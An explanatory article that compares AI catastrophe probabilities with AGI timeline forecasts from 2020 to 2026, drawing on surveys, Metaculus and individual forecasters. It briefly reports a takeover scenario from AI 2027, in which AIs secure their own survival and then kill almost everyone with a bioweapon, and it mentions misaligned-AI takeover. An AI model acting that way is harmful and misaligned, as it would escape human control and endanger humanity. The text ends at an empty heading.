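# Whether stated AI catastrophe probabilities rose as AI timelines shortened after 2020

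## What catastrophe probabilities and AI timelines measure, and how far timelines moved

A catastrophe probability is the chance that a person or group assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. People who work on AI often call it "p(doom)". A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a named level of ability, usually summarized as the year by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance of arrival. Between 2020 and 2026, many researchers and forecasters moved their timelines years or decades earlier. Earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare, which is a reason to expect that their catastrophe probabilities rose too.

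A large survey of AI researchers shows that timelines can shorten without catastrophe probabilities rising. In 2022 and again in 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked people who publish in machine learning when AI would outdo human workers at every task. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the median date moved 13 years earlier between the two surveys, to 2047. The median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% both times.

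AI Impacts surveyed a new sample each time, a design called a repeated cross-section, so a shift in the median may come from different respondents rather than changed minds. A panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so researchers can see when someone's answer changes. The question matters as much as the sample, because "the chance of an AI catastrophe" can refer to several quite different quantities.

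### Asking about catastrophe

Extinction, the narrowest outcome that people assign probabilities to, means that no human is left alive. Permanent disempowerment means that people survive, perhaps even well off, but have no real say over humanity's future and no way to regain it. Existential catastrophe, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, includes both of these and anything else that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, such as a tyranny that used AI to make itself unremovable. So the probability a consistent person assigns to existential catastrophe is never lower than the one they assign to extinction, and it may be much higher.

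Public statements often leave the outcome vague. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from September 2026, reports several. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, gave 10% to 20% for extinction. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave 25% for things going "really, really badly", which could mean much less than extinction. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better safeguards, and that most people could then die.

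Then there is the time limit, which questioners handle in four ways.

In a conditional question, respondents estimate how likely AGI is to cause a catastrophe if it is built. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, used this form in a survey from 2012 and 2013. They told respondents to assume that machines able to do most human professions would exist one day, without specifying a date, and to divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The 170 respondents gave the worst option 18% on average, while the most-cited AI researchers among them gave it 8%.

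A fixed-date question is about the chance of an event before a given year, such as AI causing human extinction before 2100. The answer depends on both how likely the respondent thinks advanced AI is to arrive by then and what they think will happen if it does.

A rolling question covers a fixed length of time from the date it is asked, as in "What is the chance that AI causes human extinction in the next ten years?" Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the odds of extinction within a decade at over 10%, Axios reported. His estimate covers the years up to 2036, whereas an answer to the same question in 2020 would have covered the years up to 2030.

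An all-time question has no time limit, as in "What is the chance that AI ever causes human extinction?" A p(doom) figure that appears without a time limit may seem to answer this question, but often nobody can tell whether it does, because the speaker left the limit out or a journalist dropped it. Axios, for example, prints Hinton's figure without a time limit.

The four forms can give very different numbers for the same beliefs. For example, someone might be certain that AGI will arrive in 2045, and see a 20% chance that it kills everyone soon afterwards and no danger after that. In 2026, this person should answer 20% to the conditional question, 20% for extinction before 2100, 20% for extinction at any time, and 0% for extinction in the next ten years.

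### What a timeline dates

Timelines are also hard to compare, because forecasters define the target differently. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most cognitive or economic tasks, but the exact threshold varies by source. AI Impacts asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which it defines as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom used the same term for a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical human, which is a less demanding standard. Their respondents' median date was 2040, compared with 2047 in the AI Impacts survey. Because the two groups were forecasting different things, the later date doesn't show that experts grew more cautious over the decade.

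The size of the effect is clearest where the same people answer under several definitions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with experts and superforecasters, who are generalist forecasters with a strong record on short-range questions. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that the superforecasters' median date for a system that could pass four set tests was 2060. In a follow-up survey superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, where AGI meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or change the world as much. For AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year, they gave 3.8% by the same date. A median in 2060 and a 13% chance by 2070 are decades apart as timelines, and the gap comes mostly from the wording. (The follow-up also offered no reward for accuracy and no discussion between forecasters,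 which may account for some of it.)

For this reason the safest way to measure how far timelines moved is to follow one source with one definition. Ajeya Cotra's forecasts and the AGI question on the forecasting site Metaculus both go back to 2020. The main AI events of the period were these:

- June 2020: OpenAI opens access to GPT-3, a language model that can attempt many kinds of task from a few examples in its prompt.
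- March to May 2022: DeepMind's Chinchilla and Gato, Google's PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 appear within about two months.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- September 2024: OpenAI previews o1, the first widely used reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek follows in January 2025 with R1.
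- November 2026: METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimates that AI is substantially speeding up AI research at Anthropic.

### Ajeya Cotra, 2020 and 2022

In 2020, Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated her draft report on "biological anchors", which forecast transformative AI, meaning software with as much impact as the industrial revolution. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the podcast AXRP, she described that impact as economic growth ten times faster, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

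Her model starts from an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. From that it derives how much arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations or FLOP, it would take to train an AI system of comparable size, and how fast this amount would shrink as algorithms improve. On the other side stands supply: the money that someone would spend on the largest training run, times the FLOP that a dollar buys. Training a transformative system becomes affordable in the first year in which

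spending × FLOP per dollar ≥ FLOP required.

Cotra was unsure of every quantity, so the model produces a probability for each year rather than a single date. According to Hadshar, it gave about 8% by 2030 and 46% by 2050. Cotra's own median was about 2050, close to the model's.

By 2022 Cotra had moved that median to about 2040. Her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. Two years of evidence and further thought had therefore roughly tripled her odds of arrival by 2036, from 0.18 (0.15/0.85) to 0.54 (0.35/0.65). The model's estimate did not change. Epoch AI, a research group that compared published timelines, listed the 2020 model at 2052 and Cotra's personal judgement at 2040.

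Her most important reason was that she had changed her mind about what the AI system would need to do. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. Two years later she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of machine-learning research, because such a system would quickly help to build the more general one. For example, if researchers would need ten years to get from some starting point to an AI scientist, AI developers that made the field ten times faster would shorten that to one year.

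The lower bar also changed her view of the training required. She had assumed that a transformative model must learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, and that teaching it to do so would take training examples each lasting hours or longer. Such long examples require a lot of computation before the model gets feedback. A model that mostly writes and tests code can learn from much shorter examples, so she gave more weight to the possibility that something like GPT-3, scaled up to roughly brain size, would be enough.

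Several smaller reasons for shorter timelines came from outside the model. Deep learning had not stalled between 2020 and 2022, as it might have, and progress on some benchmarks was faster than forecasters expected. Her simple trend lines had also ignored that useful AI products would attract investment and might themselves speed up research. She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. She also gave weaker reasons for longer timelines, including that companies had been slower to commercialise language models than she had expected.

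Cotra's 2050 and 2040 dates therefore refer to slightly different events. Some of the ten-year shift came from lowering the bar for what the AI must be able to do, though it is hard to say how much. Cotra also had little confidence in the exact numbers. She wrote that forecasters save face by updating slowly, while most of her social circle already took short timelines for granted, and she could not tell which pressure influenced her more.

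Cotra's timeline continued to shorten. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* gives her median as 2036 in a discussion held in 2023. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her 2020 model was close on spending and the price of computation, but was too slow mainly because it assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when they improved by about 200%.

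### The Metaculus date for AGI

Metaculus lets anyone submit probability forecasts and combines them into a community forecast. Its main AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, opened in August 2020. For the question to resolve, a single system must pass a two-hour test in which a human tries to expose it as a machine. It must also answer questions across many fields at a high level, solve hard programming problems, and have enough robotic skill to assemble a model car from instructions.

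These criteria are an odd fit for the thing most people worry about.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls the Metaculus criteria for AGI too strict because robotics lags behind, and an AI could do most remote office work without being able to build anything. It also calls them too lax because they don't require long independent projects or new scientific ideas. But the definition has stayed the same, so forecasts made at different times can be compared. The Decoder's 2023 article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* covers the steepest change in the series.

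| Time of reading | Median date for AGI | Years away | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | 50 | 80,000 Hours |
| Spring 2022 | mid-2057 | 35 | The Decoder |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | 17–18 | Hadshar |
| Spring 2023 | October 2031 | 8–9 | The Decoder |
| About February 2025 | April 2030 | 5 | Metaculus |
| About August 2025 | July 2032 | 7 | Metaculus |
| February 2026 | 2033 | 7 | 80,000 Hours |

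Between 2020 and spring 2023, the median date moved about 39 years earlier. About 26 of those years were lost between spring 2022 and spring 2023, about 17 of them before ChatGPT came out. World Economic Forum's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023) reports a drop of about a decade in spring 2022 alone, when several AI results arrived sooner than many had expected. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out as the date moved from 2040 to 2031. The reasoning models had no lasting effect on the date. The February 2026 median was slightly later than the one from spring 2023.

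Timelines also lengthened temporarily on two occasions, the first in 2021. Metaculus has a second, easier question about "weak" AGI, whose criteria include school-level mathematics and skill at an old video game. Its forecast date was 2032 in August 2020, 2047 by October 2021 and 2036 in April 2022, according to the discussion under Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*. The date on the main question also moved later through 2021. This puzzled a commenter on Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, because 2021 had seemed to him to support the view that bigger models keep getting better.

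The other lengthening came in 2025, when the main Metaculus date moved from 2030 to about 2033. The forecast wait for AGI was therefore longer in February 2026 than it had been a year before. The company FutureSearch, which tracked individual forecasters, found that Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI 2027 scenario also moved to later dates. Only one person in its sample, the writer Benjamin Todd, moved to an earlier date during 2025.

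The group of forecasters behind the Metaculus series changes over time, which makes the series weaker evidence that individuals changed their minds. In the month around the April 2022 drop, the number of people forecasting on the weak AGI question grew from 284 to 354. In a comment on Leong's post, the economist Basil Halperin asked whether the existing forecasters had changed their estimates or newcomers with shorter timelines had joined them. The published median doesn't show which happened. The main question had about 1,500 forecasters by early 2025 and nearly 2,000 a year later, and 80,000 Hours suspects that they are unusually interested in AI.

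### 2026

The last reading in the table predates most of what happened in 2026. FutureSearch found that everyone in its sample who updated between January and April moved to an earlier date, reversing the previous year's drift. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought their dates for fully automated coding forward by more than a year, in large part because of progress in AI coding. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* that by early March, her mid-January forecast for the length of software task that AI could complete in 2026 already looked too conservative.

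Her mistake was common. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Of the groups he checked, mostly only the heads of AI companies had expected too much, and only slightly.

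In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. It would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their models had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. All of them now expect that during 2027 a company will have AI researchers that can fully replace its human ones, provided nobody deliberately slows development down. They published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the conclusion.

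Other forecasters gave much later dates, at least before METR's estimate appeared. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported that the median expert saw an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. The definition was demanding, requiring AI to handle at least 90% of the tasks in non-physical occupations at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If AGI arrives this century, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

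## How much a shorter timeline should change a catastrophe probability

A forecaster who brings their AGI date forward by 20 years should usually raise their catastrophe probability too. The right increase can range from none to fivefold or more, depending on which question they are answering and whether they think early AGI is more dangerous than late AGI.

To work it out, divide the future into periods, such as decades. For each period up to some date T, the forecaster needs two numbers: the chance *a* that AGI first arrives in that period, and the conditional risk *r*, which is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe if AGI arrives then. The chance of catastrophe by T is the sum of the products:

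P(catastrophe by T) = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + aₙrₙ

AGI can arrive for the first time in only one period, so the products can be added together. The *a* values sum to the chance that AGI arrives by T, which may be well under 100%. A shorter timeline changes the *a* values but not the *r* values, unless the forecaster also changes their mind about how dangerous AGI would be.

The formula assumes that AI cannot cause a catastrophe before AGI exists. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) takes a similar view, arguing that AI systems at the time lacked the general abilities that would make them a major source of existential risk.

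It also leaves out the delay between arrival and catastrophe. In the more pessimistic ending of the AI 2027 scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2027, robot-built industry booms in 2028, and a bioweapon kills almost everyone in 2030. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained the gap in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) by saying that the AIs "are not in a rush" and first make sure they could survive without people.

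A forecaster can allow for the delay by multiplying each product by the chance that the catastrophe, if one is coming, has happened by T. This adjustment can matter a lot over a short window but hardly matters over a long one. With a three-year delay, a forecast for 2035 counts only arrivals up to 2032, while a forecast for 2100 loses only arrivals after 2097.

### If AGI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives

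Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if AGI arrives, whatever the date. Their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2100 then rises from 80% to 95%, and by 2035 from 10% to 50%. Their probability of catastrophe by 2100 rises only from 16% (0.80 × 0.20) to 19% (0.95 × 0.20), while their probability of catastrophe by 2035 rises from 2% to 10%.

The 2100 figure barely changes because this person already thought AGI would probably arrive by then. Their new timeline mostly shifts probability from the second half of the century to the first, which doesn't affect the total when the conditional risk is constant.

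Real forecasts also leave little room for shorter timelines to raise the risk for the century. Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting group, reported that its members had previously given AGI a 32% chance of arriving by late 2042 and a 73% chance by 2100. If they had become certain that AGI would arrive by 2100, without changing their estimate of the chance of catastrophe if it did, their risk for the century would have risen at most 1.4 times. Certainty of AGI by late 2042 would have tripled their risk for that date.

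A delay between AGI and catastrophe would lower the near-term probability. If the hypothetical forecaster gives AGI a 35% chance by 2032 and expects any catastrophe to come three years after AGI arrives, their probability of catastrophe by 2035 is 7% rather than 10%, which is still several times what it was before their timeline shortened.

### If early AGI is more dangerous

Many people think the arrival date itself matters. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* argues that if transformative AI arrives later than 2027, governments, companies and individuals will have had more time to get used to AI and will probably be better at adopting more advanced systems. Progress after AI takes over AI research would probably also be slower, leaving more time to notice and fix problems.

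In the happier ending of AI 2027, the leading company slows down and its AIs turn out to be aligned. Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors had tried to write a version that would still end well if a pause of two or three months were not enough to solve alignment. They could not find one that seemed realistic, because it required too much geopolitical luck.

Now give the invented forecaster a conditional risk of 30% if AGI arrives before 2040 and 15% if it arrives later in the century.

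| | Conditional risk | Arrival, before the update | Arrival, after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2040 | 30% | 15% | 60% |
| 2040 to 2100 | 15% | 65% | 35% |
| Not by 2100 | – | 20% | 5% |
| **Risk by 2100** | | **14.25%** | **23.25%** |

As before, the chance of AGI by 2100 rises from 80% to 95%, but the risk of catastrophe by 2100 now rises by 9 percentage points instead of 3.

The 9-point rise has two causes. Before the update, the average conditional risk across all arrivals this century was 17.8% (14.25/80). At that average, the extra 15 points of arrival probability add about 2.7 points of risk. The other 6.3 points come from arrivals moving into the more dangerous period, which raises the average to 24.5%. Valuing the extra arrivals at the new average instead changes the split to 3.7 and 5.3 points. Either way, most of the rise comes from AGI arriving earlier rather than from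 AGI becoming more likely.

The formula's result for the century depends mainly on how steeply conditional risk falls with time, which forecasters seldom publish. Samotsvety (2022) comes close, reporting 11 members' answers to several related questions. They gave 38% for existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrives by 2070. They also gave 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 and 81% for transformative AI by 2100, which together imply a conditional risk of about 31%. The 38% and 31% are hard to compare, because an existential catastrophe from AI need not be a takeover by misaligned AI and the questions define the AI differently. The higher figure may therefore not mean that the members saw earlier arrival as more dangerous. The members also disagreed widely, with answers to the 38% question running from 4% to 98%.

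### Lifland's table

In *Forecasting thread* (September 2022), Lifland published the numbers needed for the formula. In what he called an exploratory exercise, he estimated the risk if AGI arrived in each of five periods and gave a rough chance of it arriving in each. He wrote that earlier surveys had covered timelines and catastrophe probabilities but, as far as he knew, none had examined how risk varies with the arrival date.

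His total was about 50%, and he built the conditional figures from the ways in which things could go well:

- Alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and common-sense safety work is enough (10%).
- People solve it through hard technical work, with little help from governance and probably a lot of help from weaker AIs (20%).
- People solve it through hard technical work and strong coordination, which slows development and allows plenty of time with systems that are useful for research but not yet very dangerous (20%).

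Timing makes little difference if alignment is easy. Lifland thought more time probably helps with the technical work, partly because the field of AI safety can grow, but he had some doubt because a later AGI might come after less time spent working with strong systems. He was unsure whether delay helps coordination. It probably brings more warning shots, but the companies in the lead by then might care less about alignment. He concluded that timelines matter "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount", and his conditional risk estimate falls by only five points from each period to the next.

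Lifland's timeline has since become much shorter. His 2022 shares imply a median arrival around 2050. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the same median for July 2022 and puts his January 2026 median at the start of 2035. The table below keeps his 2022 conditional risks but uses arrival shares with a 2035 median. The rest of the shorter distribution is illustrative and not Lifland's, with 15% of arrivals between 2035 and 2040 and a long tail after that.

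| AGI arrives | Conditional risk (2022) | Share in 2022 | Contribution to risk | Shorter share | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0.65 | 0% | 0 |
| 2025 to 2030 | 60% | 8% | 4.8 | 25% | 15 |
| 2030 to 2040 | 55% | 28% | 15.4 | 40% | 22 |
| 2040 to 2060 | 50% | 25% | 12.5 | 15% | 7.5 |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 17.1 | 20% | 9 |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **50.45** | **100%** | **53.5** |

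Moving the median AGI arrival date 15 years earlier raises the total probability of catastrophe by three percentage points. All of the increase comes from earlier arrival, because Lifland's table already treated AGI as certain to arrive eventually, with the shares in both columns adding up to 100%.

Different guesses about the shape of the distribution would not change this result much. Moving another ten percentage points of probability from arrival after 2060 to arrival before 2030 adds 1.5 points to the probability of catastrophe. Even if Lifland became certain that AGI would arrive before 2030, these conditional risks would raise his estimate only to 60%. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that his median had moved again, to a date about a year and a half earlier, but this table implies only a tiny effect on his risk estimate.

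The shorter timeline hardly changes Lifland's all-time probability of catastrophe, but it raises the part that comes from AGI arriving soon much more. In 2022, AGI arriving before 2040 contributed about 21 percentage points to the total. With the shorter timeline, it contributes 37. The contribution from AGI arriving before 2030 almost triples, from 5.5 points to 15.

Combining the two sets of numbers raises two problems. Lifland's post doesn't define AGI, while the 2026 median is for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It was also unclear for a long time whether the AI Futures forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. In its mid-2026 update, AI Futures Project acknowledged that some of its forecasters had been assuming no such slowdown, and decided that all its future forecasts would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone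 who thinks a deliberate slowdown is likely would need to move some of the arrival shares later before putting them into the formula.

The gentle slope in Lifland's table is also only one person's opinion. His thread led to an October 2022 Metaculus question, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?*, where the slope is much steeper. In November 2025, its risk figures were 50% for AGI arriving in 2025 to 2029, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040 to 2059 and 15% for the rest of the century. The figure for AGI arriving by the end of 2024, which had already passed, was also 50%.

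With these conditional risks, the total is about 22% using Lifland's 2022 arrival shares and about 29% using the shares for the shorter timeline. The same change in timeline adds only 3 points to Lifland's total, which starts higher, so the risk rises by roughly a third here and a sixteenth there. I would not rely heavily on the Metaculus numbers themselves.

The question does not close until 2125, so forecasters have little incentive to be accurate, and nobody could reward those who correctly predicted extinction. But the comparison shows that two people could change their timelines by the same amount and reasonably change their risk estimates by very different amounts, if they disagree about how much timing affects risk.

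### What to expect from each type of question

These calculations give a prediction for each way of asking about catastrophe, assuming the forecaster's conditional risk for each arrival date stays the same.

| Question | AGI equally dangerous at any date | Early AGI more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional ("if people build AGI") | No change | Modest rise |
| Fixed date, near (by 2035) | Large rise | Large rise |
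| Fixed date, far (by 2100) | Small rise | Moderate rise |
| Rolling (in the next ten years) | Large rise | Large rise |
| All-time | Little or no change | Modest rise |

How much a shorter timeline should change the probability of catastrophe by a fixed date depends on the forecaster's original timeline. Someone who already gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2035 can raise that by at most 10 percentage points, so even their near-term probability of catastrophe should stay about the same.

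The answer to a rolling question, such as one about the next ten years, should change even when the timeline doesn't. Someone certain that AGI will arrive in 2045 and carry a 20% risk of catastrophe should put the ten-year risk at 0% in 2026 and 20% in 2036, without having learned anything new, because only the later window includes 2045.

Lifland's figures give a sense of how large this effect can be. If arrivals are spread evenly within each of his 2022 periods, his ten-year risk in September 2022 comes to about 10%. The same forecast, carried forward to January 2026 without AGI having arrived, gives about 13%. The shorter arrival shares give about 30%. Most of the increase therefore reflects the shorter timeline, but a few points of it come from the calendar alone. (All three figures ignore any delay between arrival and catastrophe.)

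Conversely, if forecasters always put AGI about seven years away, the probability of a catastrophe within the next ten years can stay the same while the forecast date for AGI moves later.

### When the news also changes conditional risk

The discussion so far has held the conditional risks fixed, but evidence that shortens someone's timeline often also affects how dangerous they should expect AI to be. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, for example, suggests that AGI will arrive sooner and that there will be less time to correct mistakes once it does, which should raise conditional risk. If the new systems also turn out to be easier to understand or steer than people had feared, that should lower it.

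The probability of catastrophe that forecasters assign to AGI arriving in a given year can also change as their expectations about timing change. For a forecaster in 2020 with a median of 2060, AGI in 2030 would have been a shock, probably caused by an unexpected breakthrough that left institutions unprepared. A forecaster in 2026 might see the same arrival date as a continuation of existing trends, and could reasonably give a lower probability of catastrophe if AGI arrives that year. They could also give a higher one if they had expected governments to prepare and had watched them fail to.

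We can therefore calculate how much reassurance a forecaster would need to keep their answer unchanged. In the example where early AGI is twice as dangerous, the risk by 2100 stays at 14.25% if both conditional risks fall by about 39%, from 30% to 18% for early arrival and from 15% to 9% for late arrival. With Lifland's table, cutting every conditional risk by about 6% would cancel the effect of the shorter timeline on the total. A forecaster could easily make an adjustment that small without noticing, and rounding to the nearest 10% would hide it.

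An unchanged probability of catastrophe is much harder to justify for near dates than for distant ones. If a forecaster's chance of AGI by 2035 rose from 10% to 50%, they would have to cut their estimate of the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives from 20% to 4% to keep their probability of catastrophe by 2035 at 2%. A forecaster can adopt a much shorter timeline and consistently keep the same probability of catastrophe by 2100, or at any time, but keeping the same probability for the next ten years usually requires them to have become far more optimistic about what happens after AGI arrives.

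## Surveys of machine-learning researchers, 2016 to 2026

AI Impacts runs the largest surveys covering both AI timelines and catastrophe risk. Its median risk figure stayed at 5% while timelines shortened. A big limitation in comparing the two is that none of the repeated risk questions has a near deadline, where a shorter timeline should matter most.

### How AI Impacts ran the surveys

AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, asking nearly identical questions each time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest account of the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

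The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2016, 352 people responded. In summer 2022, AI Impacts invited a random half of the previous year's authors, and 738 (17%) responded. In October 2023, it invited everyone who had published the previous year at those two conferences, at three others or in one journal. It reached about 18,500 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses (15%).

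The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that opinions about risk would not affect who took part. In 2023 AI Impacts also offered participants $50, after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate a lot.

To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of the questions, and it also randomly varied their wording. When asked about the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), half the respondents estimated how many years until its chance of arrival reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years.

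Grace and colleagues turn these answers into one date in two steps. They fit a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, which gives that person's probability of HLMI by any year. Then they average the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is person i's probability that HLMI arrives by year t, the combined forecast for N people is

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

and the headline date is the year when F(t) reaches 50%. This is slightly different from the middle respondent's own date, though people usually call it the median.

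The question format strongly affects the forecasts. In 2023, respondents who were asked for a number of years put HLMI 17 years away, while those who were asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The 2047 date combines these two very different answers. AI Impacts split respondents evenly between the formats in both 2022 and 2023, so the format shouldn't distort the change between those years.

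### Dates and risks

The table shows the year by which the combined forecast reaches 50%, beside answers to a question about the long-run effects of HLMI. Respondents to that question assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The "full automation" date is when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

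| Survey | HLMI | Full automation | "Extremely bad", median | "Extremely bad", mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 5% | – |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% | 14% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% | 9% |

The drop in the HLMI date is too large to be sampling noise. Grace and colleagues estimate that, among people who answered in years, the difference between the 2022 and 2023 surveys was about 12 years, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 17.

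The steady 5% median can hide changes in opinion because so many respondents choose round numbers. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, while 25% gave it no chance. If three more respondents in every hundred had answered 10% or higher, the median would have doubled. In 2023, the share answering at least 10% fell to 38%, but the median stayed at 5%.

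The mean, which is sensitive to shifts like this, fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. Chance is an unlikely explanation, given 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023. Even if answers varied as much as they did on the survey's extinction questions, a five-point fall would be nearly five standard errors.

On this measure, researchers' estimate of the risk fell as their timelines shortened. But the mean probability of an extremely good outcome also fell, so the answers moved towards less extreme outcomes. The 2023 survey may have included more people without strong views, since 95% of those who started it finished, compared with 73% in 2022. That is a guess, and Grace and colleagues don't offer an explanation.

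AI Impacts also asked about extinction directly. It added these questions in 2022 because "extremely bad" had turned out to be ambiguous, and each respondent saw only one of them. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) give the full results:

| What respondents estimated the chance of | 2022 mean | 2023 mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 15.7% | 16.2% | 5% in both years |
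| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 20.5% | 19.4% | 10% in both years |
| AI advances causing the same within 100 years | – | 14.4% | 5% |

These means barely changed. But the 2022 figures come from only 149 answers to the general extinction question and 162 to the one about control. Based on the published sample sizes and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the general question runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 4, so a modest increase could easily have gone undetected.

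Answers to the two kinds of question are also hard to reconcile. In 2022 the mean probability was 14% for an "extremely bad" outcome and 15.7% for extinction or disempowerment. In 2023 the means were 9% and 16.2%. A consistent respondent should usually give the higher number to the "extremely bad" question, because it assumes HLMI has been developed, unless they think weaker AI is a large part of the danger. Dividing 100% among five outcomes might lower the share given to the worst one, but respondents did that in both years, so it can't explain why the gap grew.

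Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the control question should have received lower probabilities than the question about extinction from AI overall. It received higher ones in both years. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that this might be an accident, since different people had answered the two questions and the median was near the divide between 5% and 10%. That explanation became less plausible when the same pattern appeared in the much larger 2023 sample, where the gap between the means was more than two and a half standard errors. Mentioning loss of control seems to have raised people's answers by about three percentage points, more than the answers to either extinction question changed between the surveys.

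### What the questions could detect

The long-run question is conditional, so answers should rise after timelines shorten only if respondents think early arrival is more dangerous or have changed their minds about the danger for some other reason.

The general extinction question and the control question have no time limit and are not conditional on anyone building HLMI. The probabilities respondents give could therefore also rise if they came to think advanced AI was more likely ever to arrive. The general question includes disasters in which people deliberately misuse AI, whereas the control question excludes any in which people stay in control of it.

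A rough calculation shows how much shorter timelines might have raised answers to the general question. Eli Lifland's published conditional risks, which fall gently with later arrival, implied that a 15-year shortening would raise all-time risk by about a sixteenth. The steeper Metaculus figures implied a rise of about a third. Applied to the 2022 mean of 15.7%, those increases would give 16.7% and about 21%. The actual 2023 mean, 16.2%, fits the gentle slope easily and is just outside the confidence interval for the steep one. So the average researcher probably either did not see early AI as much more dangerous or did not reflect that view in their answer.

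Only the 100-year question has a deadline, and AI Impacts first asked it in 2023, so there are no earlier answers to compare. It would also be a weak test of the effect of shorter timelines, because the combined forecast in both years put HLMI well within the next century. The 100-year mean in 2023 was less than two percentage points below the mean without a time limit, so respondents apparently expected most of the danger to come within 100 years. A question about the next 10 or 20 years would have been much more useful.

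Other answers suggest that researchers changed when they expected HLMI but not what they expected to follow. In all three surveys, the median estimates for the two years after HLMI were a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than people at every profession and a 20% chance that technological progress would become explosively fast. One reason to worry about AI arriving early is that it might improve too quickly for anyone to respond, but respondents did not come to see this as more likely.

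Researchers grew more concerned over the whole period, but not when their timelines shortened. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, and then only to 70% in 2023. The median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10% between 2016 and 2022, and stayed there. Over those six years, the HLMI date moved by one year and the date for full automation moved decades later. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, but the answers about concern hardly changed, even though ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two widely publicised open letters about AI risk appeared in that period.

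### A reading from before GPT-3

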